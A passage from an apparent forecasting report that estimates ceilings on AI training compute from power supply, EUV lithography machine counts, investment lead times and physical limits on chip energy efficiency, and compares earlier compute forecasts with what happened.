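The paper assumes that each year training compute grows 4.2-fold, efficiency improves by 33% to 52% and runs get 10% to 20% longer. At the middle of these ranges, the power needed for the largest run would grow about 2.6-fold a year (4.2 / (1.15 × 1.42)). The largest runs would go from around 100 MW in early 2025 to 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

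Duration is the hardest of these inputs to judge. The longest training runs had been getting 26% to 50% longer each year, which reduces peak power by spreading the same energy over more time. Runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Earlier work by Epoch AI found that a run lasting more than about 15 months would do worse than one that started later and finished at the same time. If developers keep runs short, they will need more power at once to keep compute growing at its old rate. They might instead accept slower growth, in which case the upper half of the range is too high.

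The range of 4 to 16 GW is a forecast of demand, so it cannot serve as a ceiling. Epoch AI said in its summary of the paper that it had not modelled the obstacles to supplying this much power, and that the upper end in particular might not be feasible. The paper also forecasts that US AI data centers will have more than 50 GW by 2030, which gives a rough figure for supply. If one run could use 26% of that, as in the 2024 study, it would have more than 13 GW.

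Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, extends the same trends and reaches similar estimates of about 10 GW and 10²⁹ FLOP for the largest run of 2030. It also describes this run as 1,000 times larger than the largest of 2025, which implies closer to 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so 10²⁹ seems to be rounded. Epoch AI saw no single compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030. It thought the most likely causes of a change in growth were a shift in investor sentiment or regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI systems taking over much of AI research. It also acknowledged that runs beyond a few gigawatts might prove too hard to organise by then.

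### The lithography ceiling

Power estimates usually assume that enough chips will be available. A more recent ceiling is based on the number of machines that make them. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is their only manufacturer. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI development, assumes that there will be about 700 of these machines by 2031. If they made only AI chips, they could produce enough to draw 780 to 870 GW. If half their output went to AI, the ceiling would be 390 to 430 GW. Europe 2031 forecasts 373 GW of AI computing capacity for that year, slightly below this lower ceiling.

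The calculation behind this comes from a March 2026 interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. One gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 of the most advanced processor wafers, 6,000 of an older type and 170,000 memory wafers. The advanced wafers each go through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes, and the rest bring the total to roughly 2 million. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so in a year it completes

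75 × 8,760 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes.

Making a gigawatt of chips a year therefore takes about 3.4 machines, which Patel rounded to 3.5. He estimated that 250 to 300 machines were already in use and expected ASML to deliver 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 a year by 2030. That gives roughly 700 machines, enough to make 200 GW of chips a year.

Patel's 200 GW and Europe 2031's 780 to 870 GW are based on the same number of machines, but Patel's figure is for one year and Europe 2031's is for six. The table reproduces the six-year total, assuming annual deliveries of 70, 80, 90, 95 and 100 machines that enter use the year after delivery.

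| Year | Machines at the start of the year | Maximum output of AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 250–300 | 71–86 GW |
| 2027 | 320–370 | 91–106 GW |
| 2028 | 400–450 | 114–129 GW |
| 2029 | 490–540 | 140–154 GW |
| 2030 | 585–635 | 167–181 GW |
| 2031 | 685–735 | 196–210 GW |
| Total | | 780–866 GW |

A forecaster who took the six-year total for a yearly rate would set the ceiling about four times too high.

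The 50% share is a fairly important judgment. Europe 2031 puts capacity at the start of 2026 at about 30 GW, so its forecast requires another 343 GW, or 40% to 44% of everything the machines could make. The figure of 3.5 machines per gigawatt is also specific to Rubin. Later chips may need more passes, while Patel says he ignored improvements in the machines' speed. A limit in gigawatts also does not determine the amount of computing, since each new generation of chips does more with the same power.

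ASML (2026) announced in July that it would raise its EUV capacity by 30% for 2027, from about 65 machines in 2026, and that it was looking into another 30% increase for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* puts the resulting capacity at 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. Patel had not expected a little over 100 machines until the end of the decade, and then only with very aggressive expansion.

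This makes little difference to the six-year total by 2031. If ASML delivers 110 machines a year from 2028, the total rises by about 3%. Even if it kept expanding by 30% every year until 2030, the total would rise by only 8% or 9%, because the extra machines arrive late and most of the chips come from existing machines. But output in 2031 alone would be over 20% higher, and the gap would widen after that.

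Expansion takes this long partly because the machines are so hard to build. ASML depends on specialised suppliers such as Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors. It ships each finished machine in pieces and spends months reassembling it at the customer's factory. Patel also blames doubts that AI demand will last, which he says lead each company in the supply chain to build somewhat less than its customers ask for. If he is right, the ceiling depends partly on suppliers' expectations, which can change faster than their factories can expand.

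### Memory, packaging and the grid

Lithography would be the binding constraint only if everything else kept up with it. Patel expected this to happen in 2028 or 2029 and other shortages to matter more until then.

Memory was the clearest of these in 2026. StatementDog's summary of ASML's July earnings call, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), reports that tight supply was driving up memory prices and that customers were expanding heavily in response. ASML expected sales of its memory-related systems to grow by more than 75%. For several years manufacturers could also free up capacity for AI by making fewer chips for phones and personal computers. Patel thinks this source of capacity has largely run out, since Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, the leading memory maker.

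Packaging seems to have become less of a problem. Patel describes it as much simpler than making the chips, with shorter lead times. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shipments of Google's AI chips through its supplier Broadcom grew by 65% in one quarter of 2026, which would have been hard if packaging were limiting the whole industry. However, Google may have gained some of its packaging capacity because other customers got less.

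Grid connections looked like the worst obstacle in 2024. Epoch AI reported then that new US power plants waited five years on average for a connection, transmission lines took about ten years, and transformers could take two years to arrive. It therefore assumed conservatively that US data center power would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts expected, or by about 50 GW between 2024 and 2030. Patel expected the country to add roughly 20 GW in 2026 alone.

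Developers have managed this partly by not waiting for the grid. When xAI doubled its Colossus data center in Memphis to 200,000 chips, it ran gas generators until the grid could supply the extra power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest sites had reached about 1 GW by 2026. At this pace, one would pass 5 GW, the top of the 2024 range for 2030, about two years later. The 2024 estimate seems to have been too pessimistic about power, though it was meant to be conservative.

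### Why these are mostly limits on speed

Enough money and time would raise most of these ceilings. Power is cheap compared with the chips that use it. In the 2024 study, building enough gas capacity to power an H100 and paying for the electricity added only about 20% to the cost of the chip, a figure projected to reach about 40% by 2030 as chips deliver more computing per dollar. The three and a half lithography machines needed to make a gigawatt of chips a year cost about $1.2 billion, while the data center for those chips costs about $50 billion. A developer who needed more power or more lithography machines could easily pay double for them.

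Spending more money can't deliver the machines or power lines this year. For dates closer than the lead time, supply depends almost entirely on orders that companies have already placed, so the ceiling is nearly fixed. For later dates, supply depends on what companies decide to order. Forecasters can base an estimate of chip supply for 2028 on factories already under construction, but an estimate for 2035 is mostly a guess about future investment.

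A long lead time does not necessarily slow growth. If companies always ordered five years ahead and judged demand correctly, capacity could grow as fast as if they ordered one year ahead. Growth slows when lead times get longer as projects get larger, or when investors wait to see how one project turns out before paying for the next.

Edelman and Ho (2025) argued in an article for Epoch AI that investors would be unwilling to increase spending a thousandfold at once because the returns were so uncertain. They expected investors to prefer steps of about tenfold and to wait after each one for the resulting models to reach the market. Each tenfold step also requires a new kind of construction project, and the larger projects take longer.

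| What the developer has to do | Size of its investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

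From this table Edelman and Ho concluded that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the lead time. They estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing in 2025 and that this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion after

ln(1,000/15) / ln(2.2) ≈ 5.3 years,

or around 2030. With longer lead times they expected it to take until about 2035, which corresponds to average growth of about 1.5-fold a year.

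The size of this delay is hard to reproduce. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so one extra year for each would move the date only to 2032 or 2033. If each tenfold increase instead takes a year longer than the one before, the date is about 2033. A date of 2035 seems to require that lead times had already begun to slow growth before 2025. In one place, the article also uses eight extra months per tenfold increase rather than a year. A forecaster using this result should probably apply a range of delays, starting at about two years.

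Edelman and Ho themselves gave reasons why the effect might be smaller than they estimated. Investors might not have to wait for deployment if better benchmarks or economic data let them judge a model's value sooner. Lead times can also shrink. xAI built the original Colossus in 122 days, although a project of that size usually takes up to two years, and a government in a hurry might pay for similar speed elsewhere. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and AI or robots might eventually speed up construction. Edelman and Ho thought it plausible that the effect was half as large as their estimate, but they were confident about its direction. They also noted that they might have missed some bottlenecks, such as the time it takes to train workers.

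In his interview, Patel estimates that a data center takes less than a year to build and a chip factory two to three years, though this excludes permits. He also says that much of Google's planned $180 billion in capital spending for 2026 went to deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029, and to data centers for 2027. Google is therefore ordering turbines before it sees the returns on its current data centers. If other companies plan as far ahead, the lead times in the table would delay growth much less than Edelman and Ho expected.

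### How fast supply was growing in 2026

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It had grown roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia brought out the H100 and demand surged after the release of ChatGPT. Growth showed some signs of slowing further since 2024, but these were not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips went on sale.

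This agrees well with the 2024 study. Epoch AI had expected chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year and each new chip to be 44% faster than the previous year's, so the total computing power of the chips made each year would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold annually. It had also calculated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need a world supply of close to 100 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents by around the start of 2026. If capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated in November that it had over the previous year, the supply would pass 100 million in early 2028.

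The comparison with Edelman and Ho is less clear. They measured dollars, and each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power as the year before. Spending growth of 2.2-fold a year therefore means 2.9-fold growth in computing power, and their slower path of about 1.5-fold means 2.0-fold. The observed growth of 2.5-fold lies between the two, but it covers the whole industry rather than one company. If Edelman and Ho are right, most of the slowdown would come later anyway, when developers need new chip factories.

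Training runs are still growing about fivefold a year, so the largest run takes a growing share of the chips. The weakest part of the calculation is now the estimate of how large that share can become. The 2024 study put the maximum at 16% to 40%, with a central value of 26%. *AI in 2030* says in a footnote that a frontier run uses only about 2.5% of installed capacity. If the share doubles every year, it will rise from 2.5% to 26% in less than three and a half years, and after that the largest run can't grow faster than the supply.

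A rough update of the ceiling shows how much it depends on the share of world AI capacity that a single training run uses. If that capacity starts at 30 GW at the beginning of 2026 and grows by 65% a year, it will reach about 285 GW by the middle of 2030. This growth rate is the middle of the range in the EPRI paper and probably slower than recent growth, and the resulting capacity is close to what the lithography machines would allow if half their output went to AI. If runs last 200 days and chips are four times as efficient as the H100, each gigawatt provides about 3.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run with 2.5% of the capacity would then use 7 GW and reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, while a run with 26% would use 74 GW and reach 2.4 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

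On these assumptions, the run that Epoch AI thought feasible in 2024 would need no larger share of the world's capacity than a frontier run used in 2025. Continuing the trend would take a larger run. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. Five years of fourfold annual growth would bring this to 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which needs 16 GW, and fivefold growth would bring it to 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which needs 48 GW. Both fit under the supply ceiling. But at $50 billion a gigawatt, the 16 GW cluster would cost $800 billion, more than Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest in 2026, and the 48 GW cluster would cost $2.4 trillion. By 2030, cost may well limit developers before supply does.

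## Estimating the physical limits of computing hardware

Physics limits how many operations a computer can perform per joule of energy. Because energy costs money, this also limits hardware price-performance. The limits that apply to every possible computer are too far beyond current hardware to affect most forecasts. Tighter limits depend on assumptions about the kind of computer people will build.

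### The Landauer limit

Rolf Landauer of IBM derived the minimum heat from erasing information in 1961. For one bit that was equally likely to be 0 or 1, it is

kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins. At room temperature this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a joule is enough to erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. Experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012, according to Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*.

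Erasing a bit takes energy because it merges two possible states into one. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total disorder cannot decrease, so the disorder removed from the memory must pass into the surroundings as heat. Ordinary logic merges states too. An AND gate outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and 0 for the other three combinations, so the inputs cannot be recovered from a 0. DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues calculate in *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing* that an AND gate with equally likely inputs must give off at least 0.82 kT of heat each time it operates.

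They also warn that the limit applies to each lost bit, not to each operation. Their example is an artificial synapse, a memory cell that changes only when it receives new data. If 1% of inputs can change the cell and only 1% of those carry new data, the minimum heat averages about 0.0006 kT per step, over a thousand times less than for the AND gate.

A forecaster who wants a limit in FLOP therefore has to guess how many bits each operation loses. The research group Forethought made such a guess in a rough research note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). An operation that takes in two eight-bit numbers and returns one loses at least eight bits, which Forethought rounded up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. That gives 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above the 10¹³ it assumes for current chips.

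### Why real chips use so much more

An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² sixteen-bit operations per joule. Each operation takes 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, enough to erase 240 million bits at the Landauer limit.

Part of the gap comes from the need for reliability. Heat randomly disturbs the signals in a chip, so a signal with energy E has a chance of roughly e^(−E/kT) of ending up in the wrong state. At the Landauer limit that chance is one in two. The engineer Michael Frank argued in *Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing* (2005) that signal energies could not practically go much below 40 kT, where the chance of an error is about 10⁻¹⁷. Even 40 kT may be too low for a modern chip. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, Frank's error rate would produce over 200 errors a second. Raising the signal energy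 to 60 kT would cut this to one error every three months. Reliability therefore raises the minimum energy to less than a hundred times the Landauer limit.

Cooling the chip does not help, because its heat must eventually go into surroundings at about 300 kelvins. Frank shows that the total energy given off depends on that outside temperature, however cold the chip is.

The rest of the gap comes from how engineers build chips. Each electron in a signal needs its own energy barrier to stay in place. In 2005 a typical signal used around 10,000 electrons, and Frank doubted that ordinary transistors could work with many fewer than 100. Each arithmetic operation also involves thousands of transistors, and wires have to carry the results. Markov reports that wires, and the repeaters that boost signals along them, account for 30% to 60% of the energy that conventional chips use.

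### Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how far engineers could close this gap while still using CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor), the technology used to make nearly all digital chips. The estimate is for operations on four-bit numbers, which take less energy to process than longer numbers and are about the shortest that might be usable for training.

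Their model adds the energy lost in switching transistors to the energy lost in charging wires:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V².

The table gives the range for each quantity.

| Quantity | Range | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | The Landauer limit with a margin for reliability |
| N, switches per operation, with one wire each | 30 to 3,000 | The simplest multiplier circuit, plus overheads |
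| C, capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads | Today's value and a tenfold improvement |
| L, average length of a wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | Five times the spacing of future transistors |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Studies of low-voltage circuits and an industry roadmap |

Ho and colleagues based their estimate for transistor switching on a circuit that multiplies two four-bit numbers. It needs 368 transistors, which they reduced to 300 because designers can usually save some by optimizing the whole circuit. Their lower estimate of 30 switches per operation assumes that a tenth of these transistors switch each time. Their upper estimate of 3,000 allows ten times as many transistors to account for control circuits and assumes that all of them switch. Combined with the energy per switch, these estimates give a limit of between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸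 operations per joule from switching alone.

A wire stores charge, and a conventional chip loses energy each time it fills and empties the wire. The loss rises with the square of the voltage, so going from 0.1 to 0.6 volts multiplies it by 36. The ranges in the table multiply out to a limit of between 2.4 × 10¹³ and 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule from wires. (The paper prints the upper end as 1.3 × 10¹⁸, but this seems to be a slip, since its discussion of leakage uses 10¹⁹.)

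Leakage is the current that flows through transistors even when they are switched off. In the early 2000s the semiconductor industry expected leakage to become the main use of power, but a new transistor shape cut it by orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues estimate that leakage in an 80-billion-transistor chip could fall to between 4 and 24 millionths of a watt. In a typical case, switching and wires would use hundreds or thousands of times more power, so their model omits leakage. They add that leakage is negligible only if the voltage stays high enough.

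Finally, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation that gave equal weight to each order of magnitude within a range. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. Switching alone or wires alone would allow almost 2 × 10¹⁶ at the middle of their ranges. The combined limit is lower because both use energy, and in most draws the energy used by one of them is well above its midpoint.

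Ho and colleagues converted this estimate to sixteen-bit operations to compare it with the H100. Multiplying numbers four times as long takes about sixteen times as many steps with the ordinary method, so they divided by 16 to get 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, which is 207 times the H100's efficiency.

### How much of this is judgment

The simulation's standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. Ho and colleagues' summary for Epoch AI gives the remaining room for improvement as "50 to 1000x", which is roughly one standard deviation on each side of 207. About a third of the probability lies outside that range, so these figures are not outer bounds.

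Ho and colleagues set several of the ranges by judgment rather than calculation. In theory, transistors can switch at 0.036 volts, while studies of actual circuits found the best efficiency at around 0.2 volts. They set the lower end of the voltage range at 0.1 volts to include the practical results and exclude the theoretical one. The capacitance of wires has barely changed since 2007, and better insulating materials could reduce it by a factor of about four at most, yet the range allows a factor of ten. They also did not know how the quantities depend on one another, so they assigned random correlations, which they call a crude fix and which widens the distribution.

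The conversion between number formats matters almost as much. The size of a multiplication circuit grows with the square of the number of bits, but the energy needed to move a number along a wire grows only in proportion to the number of bits. If all the energy use grew in proportion, the limit would be 1.2 × 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations per joule, leaving room for an 840-fold improvement over the H100 instead of a 207-fold one.

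Newer chips avoid the conversion because they work with four-bit numbers directly. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) gives a peak of about 2.5 × 10¹³ four-bit operations per joule for Nvidia's Rubin chip, counting multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The central limit is 190 times higher. For real workloads, Sharma assumes only 10¹² FLOP per joule, since they also use energy for moving data and cooling and rarely keep the chip fully busy.

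Ho and colleagues report that the efficiency of AI chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, chips would reach a limit set at 50 times their 2023 efficiency by about 2038, one set at 207 times by 2044, and one set at 1,000 times by 2050. The twentyfold disagreement over the limit therefore changes the date chips would reach it by about twelve years.

Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, are far more pessimistic than Ho and colleagues. They see only a twofold improvement left on the industry's roadmap, and perhaps another fourfold before thermal noise causes trouble. On that roadmap, the energy of a typical logic signal levels off at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules around 2030, so a further fourfold reduction puts their noise limit near 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. Ho and colleagues' central estimate works out at about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules for a switch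 and its wire, about 70 times lower than that limit.

Better chip design explains little of the projected 207-fold gain in energy efficiency. Ho and colleagues' central case has 300 switches per operation, roughly what their figures already imply for the H100, so nearly all of the gain has to come from using less energy for switching and wiring. Frank and Edwards doubt that switching energy can fall that far, because a logic signal has to drive a load 30 to 40 times larger than the bare transistor channel, including wiring and the inputs of other gates.

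However, the eightfold limit applies to individual gates, and whole computers can improve in other ways. Frank and Edwards find that efficiency rose about 42,000-fold between the leading supercomputers of 1997 and 2022, with better devices contributing a factor of 200 and better architecture another 208. Their eightfold limit is also based on a roadmap for general-purpose logic, while Ho and colleagues were looking for an upper bound. The higher estimate is therefore the safer choice for a ceiling, although Frank and Edwards's may well be the better guess for chips in the 2030s.

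### What the limits take for granted

Ho and colleagues' result covers only digital chips that represent information with electric charge and keep memory separate from processing. It excludes analog computing, optical connections, carbon nanotubes and devices that compute inside the memory. Anyone who uses it as a ceiling for 2060 assumes that none of these will have replaced current chips by then.

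Markov gives an example of how such assumptions fail. Optics limits how finely a lens can focus light, which suggested that chipmakers could not use their 193-nanometre lasers to print features much below 69 nanometres. They still used these lasers for several generations of chips described as 45 to 22 nanometres, and later for 14, partly by distorting the stencil so that the blurred image came out in the right shape. The law of optics still held, but the calculation had assumed that the stencil must look like the finished pattern.

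Limits that rest on fewer assumptions are harder to get around but tend to be too loose to use. Markov cites two calculations from basic constants, such as the speed of light, that would let Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors per chip) continue for 150 and 600 years. The industry consensus at the time was 10 to 20 years, based on engineering and cost. One of the few general limits that Markov considers reasonably tight comes from the time signals take to cross space. In three dimensions, a calculation that takes T steps in sequence still needs at least on the order of T^(1/4) steps when run in parallel, however many processors share the work. Forecasts that only multiply energy by efficiency omit this limit on speed.

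### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit assumes that computers erase information, which they don't have to do. In 1973 Charles Bennett recognized that a computer could work using only reversible operations, whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs. Such a computer never merges two states, so the Landauer limit doesn't set a minimum energy for its operations.

To save energy in practice, the circuit must also recover the energy in its signals. A conventional chip clears a 1 by connecting the wire to ground, which turns all the stored energy into heat. In adiabatic switching, the circuit instead lowers the voltage gradually and returns most of the energy to the power supply, rather as a hybrid car recovers energy when it brakes. The loss is

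energy lost = charge² × resistance / time,

so taking ten times as long cuts the loss tenfold.

Frank argues that nobody has proved any upper limit below 100% on the share of energy that a computer could recover. A crystal vibrating in a vacuum can lose less than a billionth of its energy at each step, and he sees no reason in fundamental physics why engineers couldn't eventually build computers with comparable losses. He thinks reversible designs have lacked commercial interest partly because conventional chips could still be improved, which made switching an unnecessary risk. Conventional chips now have less room for improvement than they did then.

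In preliminary modelling, Frank and Edwards found that adiabatic circuits could be up to about 400 times as efficient as conventional ones made with the same manufacturing process. The largest gains came when each chip used only about 0.01 watts, whereas an H100 uses 700. Chips that use so little power run slowly, so a developer would need many more of them for the same training run. This is not worthwhile while power costs so little compared with chips. Adiabatic computing would make more sense if chips became very cheap, or if developers could not get more power at any price.

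Leakage also limits how slowly the circuits can run, because a transistor leaks for longer when each operation takes longer. Frank and Edwards calculate that efficiency is highest when leakage accounts for half the power. The circuits need a power supply that can recover and reuse energy thousands of times. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, where Frank worked, designed one and simulated it with a simple load, but had not yet built a prototype that combined it with a chip.

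DeBenedictis and colleagues note that fully reversible programs generally need extra steps because they cannot simply discard intermediate results. Markov doubts that reversible logic would save energy in conventional chips, because wires and repeaters use so much of their energy. He mentions superconducting circuits that dissipate less than the Landauer limit at about 4 kelvins, but says they apparently do not scale to large sizes.

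It seems reasonable to ignore reversible computing in a forecast to 2040, but a ceiling that excludes it needs a justification in a forecast to 2100. Neither Ho and colleagues nor the Landauer limit provides one.

### From joules to price-performance

Even if hardware were free, a computer's owner would still pay for electricity. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁷ joules. Multiplying this by the chip's efficiency in FLOP per joule gives the most FLOP a dollar could buy at that price.

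This can be used to check Cotra's ceiling for price-performance. In her model, price-performance starts at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025, the price of computing initially halves every 2.5 years, and the maximum is 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar. That maximum is 2.5 million times the starting level, or 6.4 orders of magnitude above it. The table shows when her initial trend, if it continued unchanged, would reach this ceiling and several limits set by electricity alone.

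| Limit | FLOP per dollar | Year the trend reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at the H100's efficiency, sixteen-bit | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 2042 |
| Electricity at the central CMOS limit, sixteen-bit | 1.1 × 10²² | 2062 |
| Electricity at the central CMOS limit, four-bit | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2072 |
| Cotra's ceiling | 10²⁴ | 2078 |
| Electricity at Forethought's Landauer estimate, eight-bit | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 2103 |

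Cotra's ceiling is six times higher than conventional (CMOS) chips could reach on four-bit numbers, even with free hardware, and almost a hundred times higher than they could reach on sixteen-bit numbers. Reaching it would therefore require either much cheaper electricity or a new kind of computer, unless the true CMOS limit is well above the central estimate. That is not unreasonable for a maximum that applies up to 2100. If the sixteen-bit limit replaced Cotra's ceiling, growth would reach the maximum 16 years earlier, but forecasts for dates before the 2050s would hardly change. Her S-curve slows growth before it reaches the maximum, so the years in the table are too early.

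### Ceilings for the whole planet

Some models limit the total amount of computing rather than its price. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which models how AI automation would affect the economy, sets a physical maximum on hardware efficiency. As efficiency approaches that maximum, its growth slows in proportion to the orders of magnitude of improvement that remain. If half of them are left, efficiency grows at half the rate it otherwise would.

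The other limit concerns heat. Computers turn nearly all their energy into heat, and the Earth can only get rid of so much without warming up. If Q is the computing capacity that people have built, in FLOP a year, the model counts only part of it as usable:

usable capacity = Q / (1 + Q/C).

Usable capacity never exceeds the ceiling, C, however much hardware people add. When Q is a tenth of C, 91% of the capacity is usable, and when Q equals C, half is usable.

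Epoch AI sets C, its ceiling on computing, at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year. It multiplies a CMOS limit of 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule by 1% of the solar energy that the Earth receives, which is about 5 × 10²² joules a year, or 80 times the world's primary energy use in 2024. The 1% share is a judgment about how much heat would be tolerable. The efficiency limit is for four-bit operations, but GATE uses the H100's sixteen-bit speed as its benchmark for today's hardware. Using sixteen-bit operations for both would make the ceiling sixteen times lower, at about 1.3 × 10³⁷ FLOP a year.

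Neither version has more than a negligible effect today. The roughly 15 million H100-equivalents sold by the start of 2026 could perform about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year, and the heat function would remove about two billionths of that. If capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach the lower ceiling in about 18 years and the higher one in about 21.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give a higher figure, saying that 10⁴⁰ FLOP a year on Earth "seems feasible based only on fundamental physical limits". They estimate that this much computation could run 10¹⁷ virtual workers. They use the figure to argue that physics is very unlikely to prevent AI from causing explosive economic growth this century.

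They do not show how they derived 10⁴⁰, but a similar number is easy to get. They put the sunlight reaching the Earth at 4.4 × 10¹⁶ watts, or 1.4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. At the central CMOS limit, that would power 6.5 × 10³⁹ four-bit operations. On this reading, reaching 10⁴⁰ would take almost no new physics, but it would use nearly all of the planet's sunlight and leave none for crops. The figure is 50 times GATE's ceiling mainly because GATE allots so little of the available energy to computing. With reversible computing, 10⁴⁰ would not be a limit.

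Ho and colleagues give a more realistic estimate by imagining a year-long training run that uses as much energy as the world used in 2021. At the sixteen-bit limit, the run would reach about 10³⁵ FLOP, roughly ten billion times the computation used to train GPT-4. They suggest that a larger run would probably require a radical change such as adiabatic computing.

### A worked example at 10 gigawatts

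Physical limits are easier to compare with supply estimates if both use the same amount of energy. Suppose a training run uses 10 gigawatts, within the range that forecasters expect for the largest runs of 2030, and lasts 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. It uses 10¹⁷ joules. At the central CMOS limit it would perform

10¹⁷ × 4.7 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 5 × 10³² four-bit operations.

This is about 2,500 times the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Supply estimates for 2030 generally assume eight-bit numbers and allow for cooling and the time that chips spend waiting. The next table adjusts the physical limit in the same way, using the H100's overheads.

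| Step | Operations in the run |
|---|---|
| CMOS limit, four-bit numbers | 4.7 × 10³² |
| Converted to eight-bit numbers (divided by 4) | 1.2 × 10³² |
| Only 700 of every 1,700 watts reach the chips | 4.8 × 10³¹ |
| Chips achieve 40% of their rated speed | 1.9 × 10³¹ |
| The same energy with chips four times as efficient as the H100 | 1.9 × 10²⁹ |

On equal terms, the physical limit is about 100 times what a run of this size could achieve with plausible 2030 chips. The naive comparison exaggerated the gap by a factor of 25, mostly because of the number format and the power that never reaches the chips. Better cooling and higher utilization could recover some of that factor without any change to the chips. If efficiency improves by 42% a year, the middle of the range EPRI and Epoch AI assumed, chips would close a hundredfold gap in about 13 years, by around 2043.

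## How earlier ceilings compared with what happened

Forecasters have published ceilings for AI training since 2018 and for chip making since at least the 1970s. Comparing these ceilings with what happened suggests how wide a range to put around a new one. In some cases, growth slowed for reasons unrelated to the ceiling.

### The 2018 compute trend

OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the compute used in the largest AI experiments was doubling every 3.5 months, a rate that soon proved too fast. Hadshar notes that a later analysis with more data found a doubling time of about six months, and Epoch AI reports evidence that the faster trend was already breaking down when OpenAI published its estimate. Over five years, compute grows about 145,000-fold if it doubles every 3.5 months and about 1,000-fold if it doubles every six.

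Carey projected from the faster trend that spending would reach $20 billion, the limit for a company, in roughly 2022 and $200 billion, the limit for the US government, in roughly 2023. Spending never came close enough to either limit to test it. The most expensive known training run of 2022, for OpenAI's GPT-4, cost about $40 million in hardware and energy, or 0.2% of the company limit. The trend had begun to break when the largest experiment cost around $10 million, or 0.05% of that limit.

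The dates were correct as upper bounds but did not help predict when growth would slow. Lohn and Musser's projection has the same weakness. It put the cost of the largest training run in October 2022 at $3.5 billion, almost 90 times the cost of GPT-4. A forecaster who combines a steep trend with a high ceiling implicitly predicts that growth will continue at the trend rate until it reaches the ceiling, and in this case that prediction was wrong.

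### What the largest runs of 2024 and 2025 cost

For 2024 the best candidate is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained between May and September of that year. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of each range (taking geometric means) gives

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million.

Each range covers 80% of the probability. If the three errors are independent, the 80% interval for the cost is about $200 million to $750 million.

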